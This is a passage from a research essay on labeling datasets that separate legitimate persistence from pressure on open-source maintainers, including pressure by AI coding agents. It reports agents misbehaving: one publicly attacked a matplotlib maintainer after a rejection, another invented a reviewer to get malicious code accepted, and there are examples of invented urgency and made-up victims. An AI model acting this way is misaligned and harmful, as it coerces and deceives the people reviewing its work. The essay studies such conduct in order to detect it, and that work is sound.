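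Published scores for predicting reopenings are misleading about how well prediction would find more such cases. When Mohamed and colleagues tested their 2020 predictor on the web framework Bootstrap, it had a precision of 48%, found 60% of the reopened pull requests and was 79% accurate. All three figures can be right only if about 20% of the test cases were reopened pull requests, but the real share at Bootstrap was 1.8%. At that share, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

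### Reversals that don't show a mistake

Accidental closings are usually easy to recognize because the same person reopens the pull request within minutes, often with an apology and without any dispute. Other pull requests are closed for technical reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* includes a category for pull requests aimed at the wrong branch, which the contributor has to resubmit. If the second attempt succeeds, the maintainers have accepted code that they never rejected on its merits. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that 5.4% of the rejections it examined were pull requests opened only to run automated checks, so a later merge of the same code isn't a reversal either.

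A later merge is harder to interpret when the code has been revised. If a maintainer closes a patch because it lacks tests and merges it once the contributor has added them, the rejection was probably right. But contributors sometimes make cosmetic changes so that a maintainer can back down without embarrassment, and a rejection can be wrong even if the code later improves. Annotators should ask whether the revision dealt with a valid objection.

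Priorities change too. A project might refuse support for an old operating system because nobody can maintain it, then accept the same patch a year later when a volunteer offers to. Both decisions may have been right. The later merge is evidence that the rejection was wrong only if the reason for accepting the patch already held when the maintainers rejected it.

### When pressure works

A maintainer may reopen and merge a pull request because she discovered that rejecting it was a mistake or because she gave in to pressure. The recorded events are the same either way. If researchers treat every reversal as proof of a wrong rejection, they will label some rejections wrong only because somebody bullied the maintainer into reversing them.

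The error can then affect the pressure label. An annotator who believes that the maintainers eventually admitted their mistake will tend to read forty hostile comments as persistence in a good cause. The most effective pressure is therefore the most likely to be labeled as legitimate disagreement. If a detector correctly flags those comments, the flag will be counted as a false positive, and one of the most worrying kind, because it seems to put valid work at risk.

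How often this happens is unclear. Jiang and colleagues' category of changed minds could include both people who were persuaded and people who were worn down. Some evidence suggests that decisions depend on more than the code. Li and colleagues found that maintainers choosing between duplicates prefer those with deeper discussion and more active responses from the contributor, and they cite earlier work in which community support influenced decisions. Both can be good reasons to accept a contribution, and neither is coercion. Someone who answers questions promptly will probably also fix bugs promptly, and support from many users may show that a feature is needed. But an agent can keep replying promptly indefinitely, and someone who controls several accounts can fake community support.

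Three kinds of evidence help to separate a correction from a capitulation.

The timing of new information can help show why maintainers reversed a rejection. The annotator lists each relevant fact that the maintainers lacked when they closed the contribution, such as a failing test or another user's crash report, and notes when it first appeared. A reversal soon after a new fact looks like a correction, while one after the tenth repetition of an old argument looks like exhaustion, although the maintainer may have tested the patch privately in the meantime.

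Comparing the rejected code with the merged code helps explain the reversal mainly when the code changed. If the contributor fixed what the maintainer had objected to, we needn't assume that the rejection was wrong or that the maintainer gave in to pressure. If the code is unchanged, either is possible.

The maintainer's stated reason for a later merge can show whether it corrected a mistaken rejection or gave in to pressure. "Merging this so that we can all get some sleep" is fairly strong evidence of capitulation, because few people would invent it. A technical explanation is weaker evidence of a correction, since a maintainer who has given in may prefer to sound persuaded. Annotators should check whether the explanation is true and whether it already applied when the maintainer closed the contribution.

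The image library from the previous section illustrates how these combine. Its maintainer closed a working fix because she couldn't reproduce the crash, which happens only on ARM processors. Suppose this time that the library has no rule about tests and that she later merges the fix.

| Between closing and merge | Code | Her explanation | What the reversal suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts a crash log from an ARM computer | Unchanged | "Confirmed on ARM, sorry" | The rejection was wrong |
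| The agent adds a check for damaged files, which she had requested | Revised | "Thanks, this covers it" | The first version was probably incomplete |
| The agent repeats its demand forty times and writes to her employer | Unchanged | "Fine, merged, please stop" | Nothing about the rejection |
| The agent does the same, but one of the forty comments contains the ARM log | Unchanged | None | Unclear until somebody runs the fix on ARM |

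The follow-ups in the last two rows are pressure regardless of what the code does. The fix in the third row also works, so a capitulation isn't evidence that the rejection was right. It leaves the question open, and annotators have to judge the code by other means or label the rejection undeterminable.

Hiding the outcome prevents much of the contamination. Annotators who assign the pressure label should see the thread only up to the follow-up they are judging, so they can't know whether it succeeded. Those who assign the rejection label should see the code, the project's rules and any new facts, but not the threats. Someone else has to prepare these versions and must keep useful evidence, such as a crash log, even when it appears in an angry message.

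### What sixty reversals are worth

Suppose that researchers follow 1,000 apparent rejections for a year and find that maintainers reversed 60 of them.

| What led to the reversal | Number | Evidence that the rejection was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor revised the code | 25 | Weak, since the first version may have deserved rejection |
| Somebody had closed the pull request by accident | 10 | None, since nobody had rejected it |
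| Pressure, with no new evidence | 5 | None either way |
| A new reason to accept unchanged code, which already held at the closing | 20 | Good |

Counting every reversal would put the share of wrong rejections at 6%. Only the last 20 reversals are good evidence, and excluding the accidental closings leaves 990 real rejections, so the evidence supports a share of about 2%. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because nobody revisited the other 940 rejections and some of those were probably wrong too.

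Even five capitulations can badly distort the measured false positive rate for the contributors whom a detector most needs to avoid flagging. Suppose each of the 20 wrong rejections drew one legitimate follow-up and the detector flags one of them, a false positive rate of 5%. Now suppose the researchers remove the accidents and revisions but mistake the five capitulations for corrections, and label one follow-up in each as legitimate. If the detector correctly flags all five, it will appear to have flagged 6 of 25 legitimate follow-ups, or 24%. Raising the threshold in response would make the detector more likely to miss pressure that works.

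## How can rejections that nobody revisited be judged?

Researchers can draw a random sample of these rejections, ask experts to review the contributions again without knowing the outcomes, and run the old code. Reversals can't replace this work. In the previous section's example, nobody revisited 940 of the 1,000 apparent rejections, and there is little reason to assume they resemble the other 60.

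### The selective labels problem

Maintainers often reconsider a rejection because somebody objected, but many contributors never object, as Raskin and colleagues found with "slop" pull requests. Some people with good patches very likely leave quietly too. A newcomer may give up after one curt reply, while an agent can keep defending a bad patch with almost no effort.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him, and the defendants whom judges release aren't a random sample. Judges may also notice things that the files omit. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one tells the judge that he plans to flee and the judge detains him. A program that rates both as low-risk will look accurate, because nobody can observe its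 mistake about the detained man.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases many people, so researchers can see how many of the cases turned out. They can then estimate how a program would have done if it had detained some of those people too, until it was as strict as a less lenient judge. A project with a lenient maintainer and a strict one might allow a similar comparison, but only if pull requests were assigned at random, and maintainers usually choose what to review. The comparison would also produce an error rate for the whole group without labeling individual threads.

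Another common remedy gives extra weight to the revisited cases that most resemble the unrevisited ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail, even when the files contain everything the decision-maker knew. They can fail here if maintainers never reconsider patches for an obscure processor, because there is then no revisited case to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases that experts decide consistently, which here could mean labeling a rejection as right if maintainers always close that kind of contribution. But consistency doesn't show that a rejection was right, since a project can also be consistent by closing every newcomer's patch unread.

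Rejected patches are easier to judge after the fact than bail denials, because a rejected patch usually still exists and people can read it again and run it. Nobody can go back and release a defendant to see what would have happened.

### How to run a re-review panel

The panel repeats the original review with people who have no stake in it.

1. **Draw rejections at random.** The researchers list all closings, remove withdrawals, accidents and closings by bots, and draw from the rest by lot. They can draw contested threads at a higher rate if they record the rates and correct for them later with sampling weights.
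2. **Mix in merged contributions.** If every case were a rejection, the reviewers would know the outcome of each one. The merged cases also show how strict the panel is. A panel that turns down 30% of what the maintainers accepted is probably applying a different standard.
3. **Prepare a file on each case.** Somebody outside the panel collects the version of the code that the maintainer decided on, its description, any linked bug reports, the rules in force that day, and a copy of the project as it then stood. The file omits the outcome, the author's name and everything said after the decision.
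4. **Collect independent answers.** At least three reviewers who know this kind of software answer in writing before they talk to each other. They say whether the change works, whether it breaks a rule that the project enforces, and whether the project had a use for it. They can answer "cannot tell" to any of these, with a reason.
5. **Reveal the maintainer's reason.** The reviewers need it to decide whether a rejection was right on the stated ground or on another one. They see it only after they have committed themselves, because it gives away the outcome.
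6. **Discuss the disagreements.** The dataset keeps the answers from before and after the discussion, since a confident reviewer can win over two others without being right.

Separate questions are useful because people disagree about some more than others. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, when several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly, and their disagreement came from criteria such as novelty and fit. An overall verdict on a patch would mix the debatable question of whether it fits the project with the usually clear-cut question of whether it stops a crash.

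*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows why the author's name should be hidden. In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated some text. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Devin's proposal doesn't count as rejected under the rules used here, because Devin closed it, but the difference in outcome is hard to explain by the code.

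Scientific journals offer weaker evidence on a much larger scale. The University of Vermont describes an analysis of more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. The journals accepted 11.6% of papers by authors from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those by authors from the least prestigious. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this gap came from paper quality, and want experiments that hide authors' names.

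Removing an agent's name doesn't always hide its identity. In Qi and colleagues' data, the median description is 39 words long for Codex and 393 for GitHub's Copilot, so a reviewer could learn to recognize either from the length. Whoever prepares the files should rewrite all descriptions in one plain format, without losing evidence. If a project has rules about AI, the file also has to state whether the contributor used AI. Reviewers may still recognize a public thread or look it up, so they should report any case they already know.

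Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes with the outcomes removed. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. When asked which it would merge, the model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. This suggests that maintainers often respond to something visible in the code, although choosing between two fixes is easier than judging one alone. The researchers also warn that the model may have seen these public threads in training, and that maintainers' comments may have improved the merged fixes before the model saw them. A panel can avoid the second problem by using only merged contributions that nobody revised during review.

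### What running the old code adds

Researchers can answer some of the panel's questions by running tests instead of debating. They can build the project as it was before the change and again with the change, then run the same tests on both versions. The most useful test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Running that test on later releases also shows whether the bug persisted. If the program still crashes a year later, the bug was real and the project had not fixed it some other way. If it no longer crashes, somebody may have fixed the bug since, so the result doesn't show that the original rejection was right.

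Qi and colleagues did this for claims about speed. They started with 480 rejected performance fixes by coding agents and drew 30 whose descriptions included a measurement. GitHub keeps the rejected version even after the contributor deletes the branch, so they could retrieve each project with and without the fix. An AI agent that didn't know the outcomes built both versions and ran the same task three times on each. They counted a numerical claim as holding if the measured improvement was at least half of the claimed one, so a fix said to triple the speed had to at least double it.

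Seven of the 30 wouldn't run because they needed a live database or a very large build. Among the other 23, the claim held for 6, held partly for 4 and failed for 13. Six of those 13 made the program slower, including one that made a database query 80 times slower. The measurements give a good reason to reject all 13, whether or not the maintainer knew it. Maintainers stated no reason for 61% of all 480 rejections. If a maintainer rejected one of the 13 without stating a reason, the label would be "right on another ground".

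These results don't mean that three-quarters of rejected performance fixes are worthless, because the sample is small and contains only fixes that reported a measurement. The agent also had to invent the task for 16 of the 23, so some might have done better on the work they were written for. Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged fixes under a stricter procedure, and only 18 worked. The two groups can't be compared directly, but a merge doesn't prove that a fix works either.

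A single successful check can also mislead. Two of the ten rejected fixes that worked at least partly had broken something else. One made a web-browsing tool 1.19 times faster, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page. Passing tests may be even weaker evidence that a fix works. For 17 of the 28 merged fixes whose tests also ran on the old code, every test passed without the fix.

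Automated checks can't settle whether a project should accept a change. In GitButler, a tool for managing versions of code, Copilot proposed storing the user's name and email so that the program wouldn't keep fetching them. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system for storing such results. A test could confirm that the patch makes the program fetch these details less often, but someone still has to decide whether a second storage system is worth maintaining. Someone also has to judge features that are outside the project's scope or that will need attention for years after their author has left.

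In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), an editor at *The BMJ*, similarly separates the technical assessment of a medical paper, which requires specialists, from the choice of papers that suit a journal's readers, which its editors routinely make. Complaints about peer review often blame the technical assessment for the editors' choices. A re-review panel can judge a contribution's technical merit much more reliably than whether it suited the project.

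### What happens when two committees judge the same paper

Peer review is the best-measured example of experts judging the same work twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a large experiment on this in 2014 and repeated it in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, in which Cortes and Lawrence, as the conference's chairs, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the repeat, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper.

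| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other did not accept | About half | About half |
| Share of one committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the last figure rises to 18.0%, almost the same as in 2014. Committees accepting papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them, so the 2021 committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

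Most of these disagreements probably weren't mistakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers the respondent said the paper was borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof.

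A second committee would have accepted 15% to 18% of the papers that the first rejected, so a re-review panel could overturn that share of a project's rejections without finding a single clear error. Some cases should therefore go to a second panel, and a rejection should count as wrong only if both panels agree and can name a fact that supports them, such as a crash that the patch fixes. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the panels are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists would agree and still be wrong.

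### What became of rejected papers

Another way to check rejections is to follow what happens to the rejected work. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). Manuscripts with lower scores from reviewers generally went on to receive fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

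These studies also have a selective labels problem, because a paper that never appears can't collect citations. Nobody knows how the other 189 manuscripts would have done. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found only 680, of which 427 had appeared in other venues. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed researchers about earlier rejections of 10,580 published ecology papers. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers had gained more citations than the median article in the journal that turned them down, but every paper in the survey had eventually been published. For the five journals where Paine and Fox could check, the rejection rates estimated from the survey were only 58% to 71% of the real ones. Some rejected papers had evidently disappeared, just as discouraged contributors do.

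### From papers to code

The NeurIPS percentages don't apply to code. The conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so many decent papers compete near the cutoff, while a project can merge every good patch it receives if somebody has time to review them. A test can settle some disputes about a patch, which should make panels agree more often about whether it works. They may agree no more often than the NeurIPS committees did about whether it fits the project's scope or is worth maintaining.

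A rejected paper can go to another journal, but a patch for one program is rarely useful to another. Unless someone maintains a separate copy of the project, researchers have no second decision on the patch to study, so re-review is more important for code than for papers.

In the earlier example, reversals gave good evidence that 20 of the 990 real rejections were wrong. Panels could find more among the other 970. Suppose researchers draw 200 of these at random and give them all to two panels. The first panel would have accepted 30. The second agrees on 16 of those, and both panels can point to a supporting fact. The other 14 are borderline, so the maintainers' judgment stands. The panels can't judge another 30 of the 200.

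Sixteen of 200 is 8%, which implies about 78 wrong rejections among the 970. Adding the known 20 gives 98 of 990, or about 10%, five times the share found from reversals alone. Given sampling error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. If all the undeterminable cases were wrong too, it would be almost 25%.

### Can outsiders judge a project's own decisions?

Maintainers may reasonably object that a panel of outsiders shouldn't overrule them, because they will have to look after the code for years and often know things that aren't written down in any file, such as a plan to delete the module next month. One reply is that the label only records an assessment. Nobody reopens the pull request, and the maintainers can ignore the panel.

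This answers the complaint about authority but not the one about knowledge. A panel that doesn't know about the planned deletion will get the label wrong, even if nobody acts on that label. Better statistics won't fully solve this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when a decision-maker may have seen more than the records show, and needs further assumptions to get a single answer.

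How much the objection matters depends on the question the panel is judging. If a maintainer said a patch didn't stop a crash and the panel can show that it did, her knowledge of the project doesn't change that. If she said the feature didn't belong, the panel should normally accept her judgment. For cases between these, researchers can ask the maintainers for missing facts after the panel gives its first answers, and record whether those facts changed any label. They should keep the questions brief and optional, because many maintainers are already tired of arguing about the pull request.

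The panel's labels can also unintentionally restart disputes. A contributor who learns that experts called a rejection wrong may cite the label in the thread and demand a merge, and an agent could do so within seconds. The demand might be legitimate, since the panel may have found a real mistake, but the maintainer would have to deal with the dispute again.

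## How can pressure be told from persistence in a written thread?

A contributor applies pressure by giving a maintainer reasons to yield that have nothing to do with the code, such as fear, embarrassment or exhaustion. A persistent contributor may tire her too, but offers something relevant to her decision or asks her to explain it.

Annotators can't read motives, and even people inside a dispute struggle to. In a survey of Google developers reported in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020), one respondent tried to believe that a reviewer simply had strong preferences about the code, but wondered whether the real cause was an argument over another project a few weeks earlier. An annotator has even less information, so the codebook, the written list of categories that annotators apply, should describe conduct they can point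 to.

### A codebook with ten categories

The invented examples below continue the dispute over the image library, whose maintainer closed a fix for a crash that she couldn't reproduce.

| Label | Category | What annotators have to find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | New evidence | A relevant fact that the thread did not yet contain | "Here is a crash log from an ARM laptop." |
| Legitimate | Answer to the objection | A reply to the maintainer's stated reason, or a change that deals with it | "You wanted an automated test, so I've added one." |
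| Legitimate | Request for reasons | A question about the decision that nobody has answered | "Is the problem the missing test or the fix itself?" |
| Legitimate | Appeal | Use of a route that the project offers for contesting decisions | "The guide lets me ask for a second reviewer, so I'm asking." |
| Pressure | Threat | A harm that will follow if the maintainer refuses | "Merge this by Friday or I'll report you to your employer." |
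| Pressure | Personal attack | Abuse of a person, as opposed to criticism of code or a decision | "You're too lazy to do this job." |
| Pressure | Publicity as leverage | Exposure that the contributor uses or offers to withhold to change the decision | "My post about you goes up tonight unless you reopen this." |
| Pressure | Invented supporters | People who don't exist, or accounts that only pretend to be independent | Three accounts with one owner each say that they need the fix. |
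| Pressure | False urgency | A deadline or danger that the contributor has made up | "Hospitals are losing scans over this," when no hospital uses the library. |
| Pressure | Empty repetition | The same request after a final answer, with nothing new | "Please reconsider," for the sixth time. |

Annotators assign every category that fits a follow-up and label it as pressure if any of the last six categories applies. For example, they label a comment with a real crash log and a threat as pressure, but also record the log as new evidence.

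Appeals are easy to mistake for an attempt to go over the maintainer's head. In interviews at Google, Egelman and colleagues heard from developers who had brought a manager or an expert into a difficult review, or had written to an internal address for help with reviews. Open-source projects sometimes invite appeals too. Raskin and colleagues quote an automated message from Electron, a framework for desktop applications, that welcomes contributors to resubmit if they think their pull request was closed in error. Annotators need to consult each project's rules, because resubmitting once is an appeal at Electron but could be empty repetition in a project that has asked the contributor not to resubmit.

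A comment may not reveal whether its supporters are invented or its urgency is false. Three new accounts that praise a fix might belong to three real users who signed up to say so. Annotators should label a follow-up as invented support or false urgency only when they have evidence, such as an admission that one person runs all three accounts, and should otherwise mark it as suspected. This will leave some successful deception labeled legitimate, so researchers should report results with and without the suspected cases.

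### When an answer is final

Empty repetition is the category most likely to be unfair to contributors, because so many maintainers close pull requests without comment. Annotators can treat an answer as final once a maintainer has given a reason and then either replied to a follow-up or said that she won't discuss the matter further. A silent closing is never final, so someone who asks for the third time why a maintainer closed their patch is still requesting reasons, at least if they leave about a week between reminders. The week is arbitrary, but annotators need some limit.

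Annotators also need a test for whether a follow-up adds anything new. An agent can rephrase one argument indefinitely, and each version will look new to someone who compares only the wording. Annotators can guard against this by trying to state the new fact or argument in one sentence, and recording that the follow-up adds nothing new if they can't.

A harder case is an agent that posts ten different arguments, all new and all trivial. Labeling the tenth as pressure would penalize a thorough contributor, but labeling it as legitimate would let a tireless one wear the maintainer down. One compromise is to treat such comments as legitimate until a maintainer asks the contributor to stop or to put everything in a single comment. After that, each further trivial argument counts as empty repetition. This burdens maintainers, who have to make the request, but annotators can find that request in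 the thread.

Other borderline cases turn on a single detail:

| Borderline follow-up | Label | A change that would make it pressure |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a stupid reason to close a working fix." | Legitimate, since it attacks the reason | "Only a stupid person would close this." |
| The contributor announces a separate copy of the library that includes the fix. | Legitimate, since open-source licenses allow this | He will tell users that the original is dangerous unless she merges the fix. |
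| He criticizes the decision on his blog. | Legitimate, since projects are open to public criticism | He offers to delete the post in exchange for a merge. |
| He asks people who reported the crash to describe it in the thread. | Legitimate, since they are real witnesses | He asks them to post the same demand every day. |
| He says when he will publish a security flaw, following the project's own disclosure policy. | Legitimate, since the date doesn't depend on her answer | He brings the date forward each time she refuses. |

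### Comment, sequence or whole dispute?

Each follow-up gets its own label, but annotators should read it with everything that came before, because the sixth "please reconsider" looks exactly like the first when read alone. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (Mishra and Chatterjee, 2023) includes a real comment whose writer promises to report somebody so that the whole internet can see how abusive they are. Annotators can't tell from that sentence alone whether the writer was threatening publicity to get a rejection reversed or only reacting to abuse, in which case the comment isn't a follow-up at all.

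*Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, by Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues, explains that existing datasets label different units. One GitHub dataset has a toxicity label for each comment, and a whole thread counts as toxic if one comment does. The Google data from the survey have labels only for whole reviews. To run a comment classifier on reviews labeled this way, Qiu's team had to give every comment the label of its thread. In a dispute with nine fair comments and one threat, this would label all ten as pressure. Labeling each comment separately avoids this problem, and researchers can still combine the labels into one for the whole dispute.

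The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per comment or per dispute. Suppose a detector flags 5% of legitimate follow-ups, and a harmless dispute contains ten of them. If the errors are independent, the detector will flag at least one comment in about 40% of such disputes. Errors in the same thread probably tend to occur together, which would lower this figure.

Some acts make sense only as a group, such as when an agent pastes the same demand into thirty threads. The dataset should link the copies and count them as one follow-up. Otherwise, a single campaign could dominate the false negative rate.

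The dataset should also include acts outside GitHub, such as messages to an employer and blog posts like the one about Shambaugh. For each, researchers should save a copy and record the time and the evidence of who was responsible. They will learn about private messages only if the recipient shares them, so they will probably miss some of the most intimidating ones.

A detector that reads only GitHub can't flag pressure that happens elsewhere. Suppose a dataset contains 200 acts of pressure, 30 of them outside GitHub, and the detector catches 150 of the other 170. Its false negative rate is about 12% on GitHub but 25% overall. Both figures are useful, so the dataset should record where each act took place.

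### Hiding the outcome and the author

Annotators should first label a follow-up without knowing whether it succeeded, for the reasons given in the discussion of reversals. They also shouldn't know who wrote it, especially whether the author was an AI.

Suppose that people and agents each write 100 follow-ups, and that 10 in each group are pressure. Annotators who distrust agents label 20 of the agents' follow-ups as pressure, including 10 legitimate ones. A detector with the same bias flags the same 20. Measured against these labels, its false positive rate for agents is zero, but the true rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. Researchers using the dataset would miss the detector's bias against agents.

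Annotators shouldn't see the author's history either. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) found in *The Landscape of Toxicity* that people who had written toxic comments before were more likely to write them again. A detector might make good use of that pattern, but an annotator who relies on it is labeling the author's reputation rather than the text.

Annotators who think they recognize a model's style can record that guess. Researchers can then check whether annotators labeled human-written follow-ups as pressure more often when they thought an AI had written them.

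A second pass should reveal the author to annotators, since who wrote a comment sometimes affects whether its claims are true. An agent that writes "I lost my holiday photos to this bug", for example, is inventing a victim. Annotators may then change a label if they name the fact that changed it, and the dataset should keep both versions. Learning that the author is an AI isn't enough to change a label. An agent can exhaust a maintainer faster than a person can because it doesn't need sleep, but that affects how much harm the pressure does, not whether a fair question is a threat.

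### Why toxicity labels are a poor substitute

Toxicity and pressure overlap, but each often occurs without the other. This limits how useful it would be to reuse the thousands of software developers' comments that researchers have already labeled for toxicity. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, define toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

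Annotation rules for toxicity show where it differs from pressure. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2020) has annotators label a comment toxic if it contains any swear word, insult, threat, attack on someone's identity, sexual reference or flirting, and non-toxic otherwise. Under these rules, threats and personal attacks would mostly count as toxic, but invented supporters, false urgency and empty repetition would usually count as non-toxic, because a contributor can use all three politely.

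Even toxic comments are mostly poor examples of pressure. For their 2025 study, Sarker and colleagues ran ToxiCR, a detector built for software discussions, on 101.5 million pull request comments, and it flagged about 0.74% of them. They checked 600 of the flagged comments by hand and confirmed 532 as toxic. Of these, 58% contained profanity, 17% insults, 3.2% entitled demands and 2.3% threats, with some comments falling into more than one category. In 12.6%, people ran themselves down, and 9.2% directed anger at software or other objects. A detector trained on such data would learn mostly to recognize swearing rather than coercion.

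Miller and colleagues found far more entitlement, in 25 of the 100 toxic GitHub issues they analyzed. They combined several search methods, including searching for threads that maintainers had locked as too heated. The 2025 sample included only comments that a toxic-language detector had flagged. That may explain much of the gap, because such a detector is unlikely to flag a politely worded demand. Miller's team also found that only 24 of 55 insulting comments used severe language, so a list of swear words would miss more than half of the insults.

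Entitlement is the toxicity category closest to pressure. Miller's team uses it for people who make demands as though they had a contract. Several of these people kept going after the maintainers thought the matter was settled, but others only complained about the software's quality. Project members also wrote some of the toxic comments, so in a toxic thread the maintainer may have abused the contributor.

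Rude people can also be right. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (Imran and Sarker, 2025) examined 203 GitHub bug discussions and labeled 81 as toxic. In 17 of the toxic discussions, a user considered the bug critical while the maintainers dismissed it or were slow to act. The bug was resolved in 36 of the 81. Resolving a bug usually means accepting that it existed, so many of these threads were probably about real faults, although the rude person wasn't necessarily right about every detail.

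Imran and Sarker found that detectors wrongly flagged stack traces, the printouts of what a program was doing when it crashed, as toxic because of technical terms such as ".ass" and "nerd-font". A contributor with a good case could therefore be flagged for posting the crash log that proves it.

### What the existing datasets measured

In the Google study, Egelman and colleagues define pushback as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. They mainly measured how code authors felt about reviewers, whereas pressure on maintainers comes from contributors. Pushback also isn't always toxic, and Qiu and colleagues give persistent nitpicking as a non-toxic example.

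The study still gives reason not to measure pressure by the length of an argument. Egelman's team flagged reviews that had at least nine rounds of comments, took more than 48 minutes of reviewers' time, or took more than 112 minutes of the author's time after the request for review. Of the authors whose reviews met all three conditions, 49% reported some form of pushback, against 7% of those whose reviews met none. Length is therefore informative, but about half of the authors whose reviews met all three conditions reported no pushback. Some authors whose reviews were flagged were grateful for the help.

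Researchers could also borrow the study's method of asking the people involved. A maintainer knows whether she felt pressured, which an outsider can't determine from the thread. Researchers should record her answer in a separate field, because a fair question can feel like pressure at the end of a bad week. Asking could also bring back unpleasant memories, which is why Miller and colleagues decided against contacting anyone.

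| Dataset | What people judged | Main problem as a source of pressure labels |
|---|---|---|
| Egelman and colleagues | Feelings of pushback in Google's code reviews | Mostly concerns the conduct of reviewers |
| Miller and colleagues | Forms of toxicity in 100 GitHub issues | Selected for toxicity, and not limited to rejected contributions |
| ToxiCR's training data | Whether each of about 19,600 code review comments was toxic | Treats most polite pressure as non-toxic |
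| Sarker and colleagues, 2025 | Forms of toxicity in 532 pull request comments | A toxicity detector chose the comments |
| Imran and Sarker | Whether 203 bug discussions were toxic | Only two of the 81 toxic threads were pull requests |

The scores of older detectors on such data are out of date. In 2020, Google's general-purpose Perspective API found 76% of the toxic comments in a set of code reviews, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was only 40%. ToxiCR later found 87% of the toxic comments in a larger version of that set, with a precision of 91%. Mishra and Chatterjee tested GPT-3.5 on GitHub issue comments in 2023, and it found 94% of the toxic ones with a precision of 49%. They blamed 46 of its 106 errors on the human labels. One comment that the annotators had marked as non-toxic insisted that people should listen when its writer says that certain values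 are correct. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee, 2024) reported F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of toxic comments found, of 67.5% on code reviews and 64.8% on issue comments.

Current models may do much better. But all these tests measured agreement with toxicity labels, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a detector can recognize a polite threat.

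### How many disputes to expect

Raskin and colleagues coded 1,779 "slop" pull requests and found that the contributor protested in 4.1% of them, or about 73. This rate is a rough guide to how many threads a researcher would have to collect. Some contributors had opened several pull requests, so 4.1% is the share of pull requests rather than of people.

Their category covers authors who questioned the decision, denied using AI, asked the maintainers to reopen the pull request, or lashed out. At least questioning the decision and asking to reopen would often be legitimate follow-ups. The annotators agreed well on who had protested (a kappa of 0.90), but they didn't separate the fair protests from the abusive ones. So at most 73 of these pull requests contained visible pressure from their authors. That limit doesn't cover pressure elsewhere, since an author could have complained on social media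 or returned under another name.

A researcher who wants 200 disputes that contain pressure would need about 4,900 pull requests like these, even if every protest involved pressure. If only a quarter did, she would need about 19,500, roughly eleven times as many as Raskin's team found.

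## How would three documented cases of pressure on maintainers be labeled?

Real disputes are messier than the image library's. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request. That July, an agent in a British government test invented a reviewer to help get malicious code accepted. In 2022, unidentified people complained about slow maintenance on the mailing list for xz, a compression tool. The tool later shipped with a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Only the matplotlib dispute followed the usual order, a rejection and then a follow-up. In all three cases, a label assigned at the time could differ from one assigned later.

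### Matplotlib: was the rejection right?

Shambaugh had written up an idea for making matplotlib slightly faster, and the project had tagged it "good first issue", a label for tasks that suit newcomers. An agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that made the change in three files. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log, reports that this cut the operation's running time by 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the agent's website identified it as an AI and the issue was meant for human contributors. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it from the closed pull request. According to the log, all this took two hours.

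Whether Shambaugh was right depends on the ground, and for some grounds also on when the annotator looks.

| Possible ground | Evidence on the day | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
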